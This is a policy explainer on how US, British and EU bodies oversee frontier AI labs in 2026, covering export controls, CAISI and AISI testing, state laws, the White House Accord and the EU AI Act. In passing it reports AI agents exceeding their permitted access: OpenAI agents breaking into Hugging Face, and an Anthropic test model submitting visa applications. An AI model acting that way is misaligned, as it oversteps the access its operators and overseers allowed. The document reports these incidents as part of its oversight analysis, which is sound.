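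However, Baran reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations or circumstances change. Anthropic left this condition out of its announcement. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". That seems fair, because Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases is not quite voluntary if Commerce can respond to a breach with export controls.

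The product returned on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic also wrote of the government's June 26 "approval". The word is strictly accurate here, because Anthropic could not legally have restored foreign access without those decisions.

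### GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. It said it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" because officials had asked it to.

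OpenAI had little reason to invent the request, since its statement meant telling customers they would have to wait and telling the government that it disliked the process. The company said it did not believe the arrangement should become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. It did not name the officials who made the request or any law they cited.

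OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear who chose the partners, since a company can "share" a list with the government for information or for approval. Gold and Semafor both wrote of "government-approved" partners, which fits what CNBC's unnamed sources said in July. A post by OpenAI's Sam Altman also suggests that the government had a say in the choice. He wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted by Hindustan Times).

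Officials were probably approving OpenAI's customers by name, judging from Altman's post and the government's index of messages about trusted partners that it sent to labs and has withheld. No public document shows officials doing this for GPT-5.6. The index is the best documentary evidence, and the earliest message it lists is dated June 25. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 both went to selected partners the next day, so that message could concern either model.

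OpenAI also had its own reasons for a gradual launch. It said it had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of the jump in capabilities and because benchmarks could not capture every way of misusing the model. Some customers would probably have had to wait even without government intervention, but judging by its complaints, OpenAI would have let more of them in sooner.

On July 8, the press reported that the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". If OpenAI was waiting for that signal, the request delayed the general release by up to twelve days. "Green light" could mean that officials granted permission, or only that they told OpenAI they had no remaining concerns, which would be consistent with the White House's denial that it approves releases.

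### Later models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed in September 2026, after the agencies finished their review framework. It is unclear whether any of the three was reviewed under it.

All three companies had arrangements that could lead to a review. Anthropic had promised early access in June, OpenAI was working with the administration on what it called a "repeatable process", and Google DeepMind had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May. But these arrangements do not show that officials tested a particular model, or that the company waited for them to finish before launching it.

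The last of the withheld messages about trusted partners is dated September 17, so officials were still clearing partners nearly twelve weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview began. The later messages might concern Astra or Fable 5.1. They might equally concern Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to it when the export controls ended. Google announced Argon on September 30, after the last message, but officials could have vetted its first users before the announcement.

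Anthropic has since released another version, Claude Fable 5.2, which it sells to ordinary subscribers and developers. Its general availability doesn't show whether the government completed a review first, because a lab could offer a model to everyone without one.

### Is this licensing by another name?

Critics see the two June cases as the start of de facto licensing. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the Anthropic shutdown. In the same article, an administration official came close to confirming the critics' view, saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration so that the government could first make sure its national security systems were hardened enough. That goal could justify a delay of a few weeks, but not by itself a permanent ban.

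Defenders of the administration's approach can point to the clause against mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 and argue that the labs took part voluntarily. OpenAI said it took the "short-term step" of a limited preview because it believed this was the strongest path to broader availability, and Anthropic published its commitments as its own proposals.

Fable 5 fits neither description well. For eighteen days Anthropic was under a formal licence requirement backed by criminal penalties, so licensing was real during that time. The order's clause made no difference, because Commerce acted under other laws. But the requirement came after the launch. Anthropic had told the government its plans and released the model without waiting for permission, so in early June at least one leading lab did not think it needed permission. Anthropic also resisted an informal request for most of an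 afternoon, although it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and had a great deal to lose.

In that case the government used a power to recall a model, which is different from a power to license one in advance. The difference matters less to the next lab planning a release, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product three days after launch has a strong reason to ask officials before launching its own, even if no rule requires it.

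The GPT-5.6 launch is much closer to what the critics describe. OpenAI limited it while objecting to the process, though there was no known legal order. The reply that OpenAI took part by choice is legally correct, but it describes the company's position less well while Fable 5 was still offline. Still, the critics claim that companies generally wait for permission, and one restricted preview lasting a couple of weeks is weak evidence of that. They would need to show that labs also waited with Astra, Fable 5.1 or Argon.

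The argument is partly about how the government should exercise control, because some of the companies involved don't object to control itself. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. A licensing law would normally give a lab published criteria, a way to apply and perhaps a deadline for a decision. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence, but not what Anthropic would have to fix to get one. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use an existing category for new technologies to publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which capabilities worry the government.

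The clearest evidence that the system is voluntary would be a lab that refused a government request and still released its model, or kept selling it, without consequences. In the one well-documented refusal, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic the same day.

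## Who oversees the labs in the United States?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off two models, but the department's own testing centre, CAISI, had no power to stop their launch. Throughout American oversight, the bodies that test frontier models can't give the labs orders. That power belongs to other bodies, which rarely see the models.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Power to compel | What it publishes |
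|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, export controls | Export Control Reform Act | None of its own | Licence requirements backed by criminal penalties | Rules and lists of restricted companies, but not letters to single companies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act | Documents about models | Documents and testimony; lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct | Lawsuits and settlements, rarely open investigations |
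| Committees of Congress | The Constitution | None | Subpoenas, usually with the majority's support | Hearings, letters, reports |
| California, New York, Illinois | State laws on frontier AI | None | Safety plans, incident reports or audits, depending on the state | Mostly left to the companies |
| NSA | Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, if the lab agrees | None under the order | Nothing on covered models |
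| National Cyber Director | A 2021 defence act; Executive Order 14409 | None; sees lists of proposed trusted partners | None | Policy papers, but not the partners' names |
| CAISI | The commerce secretary's directions; agreements with labs | Before and after release, often without safeguards | None | A few evaluations, until it stopped in 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | A charter under the president's authority | None | None | Summaries of meetings; a report to the president is due in February 2027 |

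The Pentagon can also pressure a lab, as it did with Anthropic, but it does so as a customer and has no general duty to supervise AI developers.

### CAISI's agreements with the labs

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 without an act of Congress, so its access to models depends on agreements that labs sign voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 and agreed to give the centre access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcement doesn't include the text of the renegotiated agreements, so outsiders can't tell what the labs gained or gave up.

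The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with such agreements to five. CAISI studies their models for capabilities that matter to national security, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen may be unable to give useful help, or it may be able to give a great deal and refuse only because its developer trained it to. Testers can tell which is true if the developer supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as developers often do. The result shows what a criminal could gain by getting around the safeguards, but measuring how hard that would be takes a separate test with the safeguards on.

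The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Testers may have to compare a model's answer about nuclear weapons, for example, with classified information to judge whether it is correct. Much of the expertise needed for such tests is outside the Commerce Department, so CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. They can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback.

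When CAISI finds a problem, the lab decides what to do about it, and NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements". This may be one reason industry likes the centre. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for such voluntary work and wanted the testing led at the federal level, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

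The commerce secretary has directed CAISI to serve as industry's main government contact for AI testing. But four weeks after the May agreements, Executive Order 14409 assigned the design of the new model review to other agencies.

### How much of the testing is public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful are public. In late 2024 it published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with AISI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged to lag behind American models in performance, security and cost. The total may include several tests of the same model, so it is unclear how many models the centre has examined.

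There are good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unreleased model could expose a company's plans, and details of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build one. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes its crash-test data. But the highway agency can buy cars from a dealer, while CAISI has to ask a lab for a model without safeguards, and a lab that expects an embarrassing report might refuse.

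None of this explains why the centre stopped publishing altogether, since it released reports on American models in 2024. It could also have continued with Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without permission.

### Budget, directors and the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget and 5% of the maximum value of a single lab's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI presumably prefers voluntary federal testing to state regulators that can fine it, though it may also value the testing itself.

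In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and nobody gave a public reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST's head has since also served as acting director.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that a White House office was now informally supervising CAISI. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible, but its sources no longer work there, and the AP does not say which office is involved or what it has asked the staff to do.

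Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a wider shift, with officials treating model safety as a national security matter that justifies secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argue that closer contact with the president could bring the tiny centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point about its current position, because without a permanent director, its warnings may never reach anyone who can act on them.

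Both effects are possible at once. The critics' fear could be tested by seeing whether CAISI still publishes findings that annoy the White House or a large lab, but not while the centre publishes nothing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if the administration also encourages labs to hire their own evaluators. CAISI has one advantage over private evaluators, since a lab can't switch governments the way it can drop an evaluator it pays.

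### The NSA and the National Cyber Director

The NSA's director can designate a model as a covered frontier model but can't use the June order to make a lab hand one over. The agency has wider powers to collect intelligence abroad, but they don't let it regulate American companies.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, advises the president and coordinates other agencies' work on cybersecurity. Congress created his office in 2021 and gave it no power over AI developers. He still has a say in who uses the newest models, through the vetting of trusted partners. A lab that gave a model to a partner without clearance would probably break no law, but it would be defying the White House.

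The White House also announced in July that it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, in a coordination group. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group's task as sharing information about vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems and coordinating the response. This helps the companies that have to repair the software but gives the government no extra control over the models that find the flaws.

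### Investigations by the FTC and Congress

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026 that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony, and it can ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. It could therefore obtain a lab's internal safety reports without the lab's consent.

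The FTC's powers depend on finding unfair or deceptive conduct, however, and a dangerous model doesn't necessarily involve either. The easiest case would be against a lab that broke a promise, for example by telling customers that it tested every model for hacking ability and then skipping the test. The investigation is also awkward because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that depends on the labs' cooperation, while his agency investigates some of them.

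Congress has started its own inquiries. In September, Axios reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened one into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The administration can leave members' letters unanswered. A subpoena is harder to ignore, but enforcing one against the executive branch can take years in court.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. It is less clear which committee will lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are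 lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. As an informal group, the caucus can't compel anyone to testify, so it will depend on its members' contacts in industry and government.

The main pending bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. Its requirements include internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new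 models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Even a united Democratic party would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto from a president who rejects calls for more AI regulation.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 relies on the companies to supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who described the arrangement as "self-policing". Each company promised four layers of control:

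- It will monitor its models during training and use, for risks including cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevent them from gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor will assess them too.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from both the team and the auditor.

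The third and fourth layers are the most substantial, because they bring in people who don't depend on the success of the next model. But the company would normally choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Financial auditors at least follow common standards and answer to a regulator. In December, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued about AI audits in general that lawmakers must first define what an audit should measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

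According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and no commitment requires a company to share them with the government or the public. An audit could therefore find a serious weakness without any official learning of it. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". If a signatory advertised an audit that never took place, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deception, but that would punish the false claim rather than the failure to carry out the audit.

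The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. This is legally risky because competitors that agree on how fast to develop or release products may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law, which would require the companies to take them and strengthen the legal basis for their cooperation.

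### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its name follows his order, signed on the day of the accord, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth as members and David Sacks as an outside participant.

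The report has a 120-day deadline, which falls on February 1, 2027 if the count starts from Trump's announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says the period began when the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which would move the deadline to February 12.

At that first meeting the Force divided up its work, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports:

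- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response.
- Kupor's committee handles critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson is responsible for law enforcement.
- Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on carrying out the accord.

The Force also commissioned a risk study from the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks will lead it, and many of the council's members sell the technology they will assess or own shares in companies that do. They may know the technology better than most officials, but it is worth checking whether the study draws on outside evidence.

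Michael's task, which could change oversight the most, is to develop a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. At present, federal officials may learn of an incident only if the company or a victim chooses to tell them. But Michael also wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Anthropic would have to send him reports of its own failures while its court case against the Pentagon continues, and it may worry about how he will use them.

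The Super Intelligence Force warned the labs in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case is an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. No known rule sets a federal deadline for reporting such an incident, so it is unclear what counts as delay. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether labs should have a legal duty to report. Citing the White House, NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

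Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force therefore has no legal powers of its own, but it can refer cases to agencies that do. Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise. The Force's report could provide part of the answer if the president publishes it.

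### State laws that bind developers

States have imposed legal duties on AI labs that Congress has not. These duties apply to the largest labs wherever they are headquartered, because all of them do business in the big states.

- **California:** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
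- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers much the same companies. It also requires published safety plans, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois:** The state's law requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, so a developer can't comply just by describing its own precautions.

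A lab that discovered an incident in March 2027 would have three days to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, unless lives were at risk. It would not need anyone's approval for its next model. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban from the final version of the law.

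Disclosure laws still give outsiders some leverage. If a lab publishes a plan that promises a particular test before each launch, an employee who knows the lab skipped the test has something specific to report, and California protects employees who do so. However, each lab writes its own plan, and a vague plan is easier to obey.

Audits should help with this if the auditors are competent and independent. California enacted further laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Utah is also considering mandatory audits, and state representative Doug Fiefia says lawmakers are working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

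### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but a president can't do this alone. The industry and its allies have therefore concentrated on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to override state AI laws that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

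Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can abolish state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the series of attempts.

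The administration can still influence states without a statute. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, which it called "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, particularly in a Republican state, but senators may have had other objections. Fiefia, a Republican, later unseated a senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

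Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the law, the governor signed a weaker replacement. On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado's original law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so defeating it would not necessarily endanger laws on catastrophic risk.

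The FRONTIER Act is a more direct threat to the state frontier laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which California, New York and Illinois regulate. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia has called three years "a lifetime in AI", and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze.

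The industry argues for a single federal law on grounds of cost and consistency. Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements hurt small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The small-business argument applies poorly to the main duties in California's law, which fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for the many other state AI laws, since CCIA counts 131 enacted in 2025.

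On November 19, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a floor that would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. But a state law can be stricter than the Act in one respect and weaker in another. If Congress required a yearly audit and a report within ten days, New York's 72-hour rule would be stricter on reporting, and someone would have to decide whether that rule alone stayed in force.

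Such a decision will probably not come soon. At a panel on December 1, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

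## How do Britain and the European Union oversee the labs?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models itself, but only if the labs agree to provide them. The European Union imposes legal duties on labs and can fine those that neglect them, but it leaves most of the testing to the labs. Neither Britain nor the EU requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model.

### AISI's place in government

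The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The minister said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AISI from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* also announced an AI taskforce at the centre of government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet.

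The move gave AISI no new legal powers, but its findings do reach Burnham. On November 30, 2026, he told a committee of MPs about a letter in which AISI had warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. AISI was "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI published the letter that day at his request.

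AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, based on a comparison with CAISI in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, but the same money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), so AISI's share could be small.

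### Agreements and memoranda

AISI can test models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change that.

The government has also signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three labs: Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These are published statements of intent, and they cover much more than safety:

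- **Anthropic:** The two sides would explore how Claude could improve public services, and Anthropic would continue its work with AISI on security risks.
- **OpenAI:** The memorandum covers the use of AI in government and business, possible investment in British data centres, and a programme for sharing technical information with AISI.
- **Google DeepMind:** British scientists would get priority access to some of the company's scientific tools. AISI has its own research memorandum with the company, which the AI Security Institute lists among its featured work.

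A memorandum of this kind isn't a contract, so if OpenAI stopped sharing technical information, the government could complain but probably couldn't sue. The memoranda also give the government two roles, because it oversees companies that it hopes will invest in Britain and supply its public services. A minister who wants a new data centre may be reluctant to quarrel with its owner over a test. That is a reason to watch the relationship, though it isn't evidence that AISI has softened a finding.

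The memoranda don't reveal which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the kind of early access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", which left MPs unable to tell which labs cooperate.

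Still, access by consent has advantages. A lab that trusts the testers can hand over an unfinished model with its safeguards off, answer questions about it and fix the problems they find, without lawyers checking every message. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. A lab under compulsion might provide only what the law requires. The weakness of consent is that the lab or another party can end it at any time.

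### What AISI publishes

Unlike CAISI, AISI still publishes regularly, and some of its work covers trends rather than single products. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report found that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can finish without human direction was doubling about every eight months, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

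AISI also publishes results for named models. On December 1, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved "Zero Energy", its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates a research company's computer network. AISI had spent five months building and securing the test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in just over five hours. AISI said its results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). The simulation had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a bank can't use the result to judge how likely the public version is to break into its systems.

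OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had by then been on the market for two weeks, so the public learned of the result after the launch. It is unclear how much earlier the government knew. Publishing results after a launch helps outsiders judge a model they can already use, but gives them no chance to object before its release.

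### The request to test in America first

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for a set of US organisations, without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

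Politico reported the wider request on September 24. A senior US official, speaking anonymously, explained that the labs were American and that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
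|---|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement | Confirmed on the record |
| The White House asked both labs to let US agencies test first | Unnamed officials on both sides of the Atlantic | Well reported, from anonymous sources |
| The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request | Politico's sources | Reported |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Timing, and Anthropic's remark that it was coordinating wider access with the US government | Inferred |
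| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; a British minister's statement about access | Reported, and consistent with the minister's statement |
| AISI was testing the latest generation of models by October 12 | Narayan's speech | Confirmed on the record |

The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with the policy change Bloomberg describes in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and still have been second in line. In that case, either AISI's wait became longer in September or the British only noticed then that they were second.

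According to the same official, the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners. An administration official had given Axios much the same reason in June for reviewing models at the level of Mythos. This is a sensible reason for the US government to see a hacking model early, but it explains less well why AISI had to wait. Both governments could test at the same time, and British testers might find flaws the Americans would want to know about. According to ITPro, some unnamed British officials saw commercial motives instead, and told the Financial Times that the handling of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

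On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government and the labs "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan chose the word "retain" carefully, as ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

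Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so it is not a reliable measure of how long the interruption lasted. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least September 1, and nobody has said publicly when the White House made its request or withdrew it.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google wasn't one of the two companies in Politico's report. OpenAI gave better evidence of a reversal in December, when it said AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The public evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because neither statement shows whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

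News reports also disagreed about how firm the request was. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked", while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described a policy that "required White House approval first". No published order required that approval. However, Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back the export controls that had cut Anthropic off from its foreign users in June, so the company had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

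Narayan didn't claim that the problem was solved. When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country using other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law might not have helped much. Parliament could require labs to show their models to AISI before selling them in Britain. But if the US government forbade a lab to do so, the lab could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 for other reasons. For now the British government is relying on persuasion. In November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its principles would be checks by independent experts.

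### What EU law asks of a lab

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", those capable enough that their failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU.

**Estimating the computing power.** The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Engineers often estimate the number by multiplying the model's weights by the pieces of text (tokens) it learns from, and the result by six. A model with 300 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take

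6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations,

which is nearly three times the threshold. GPT-4, at about a fifth of Biden's 10^26 threshold, would also have been above it. The Commission can designate a less heavily trained model if it is just as capable, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

**Notifying the Commission.** A lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Such a large training run has to be planned, so the lab usually knows before training starts that it will reach the threshold. The lab may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

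Under the EU's AI Act, the lab must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion. The lab does the testing itself or hires someone to do it, and the Commission's AI Office checks the work. In Britain, the government relies on testing by AISI's staff.

**Reporting incidents.** The lab must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.

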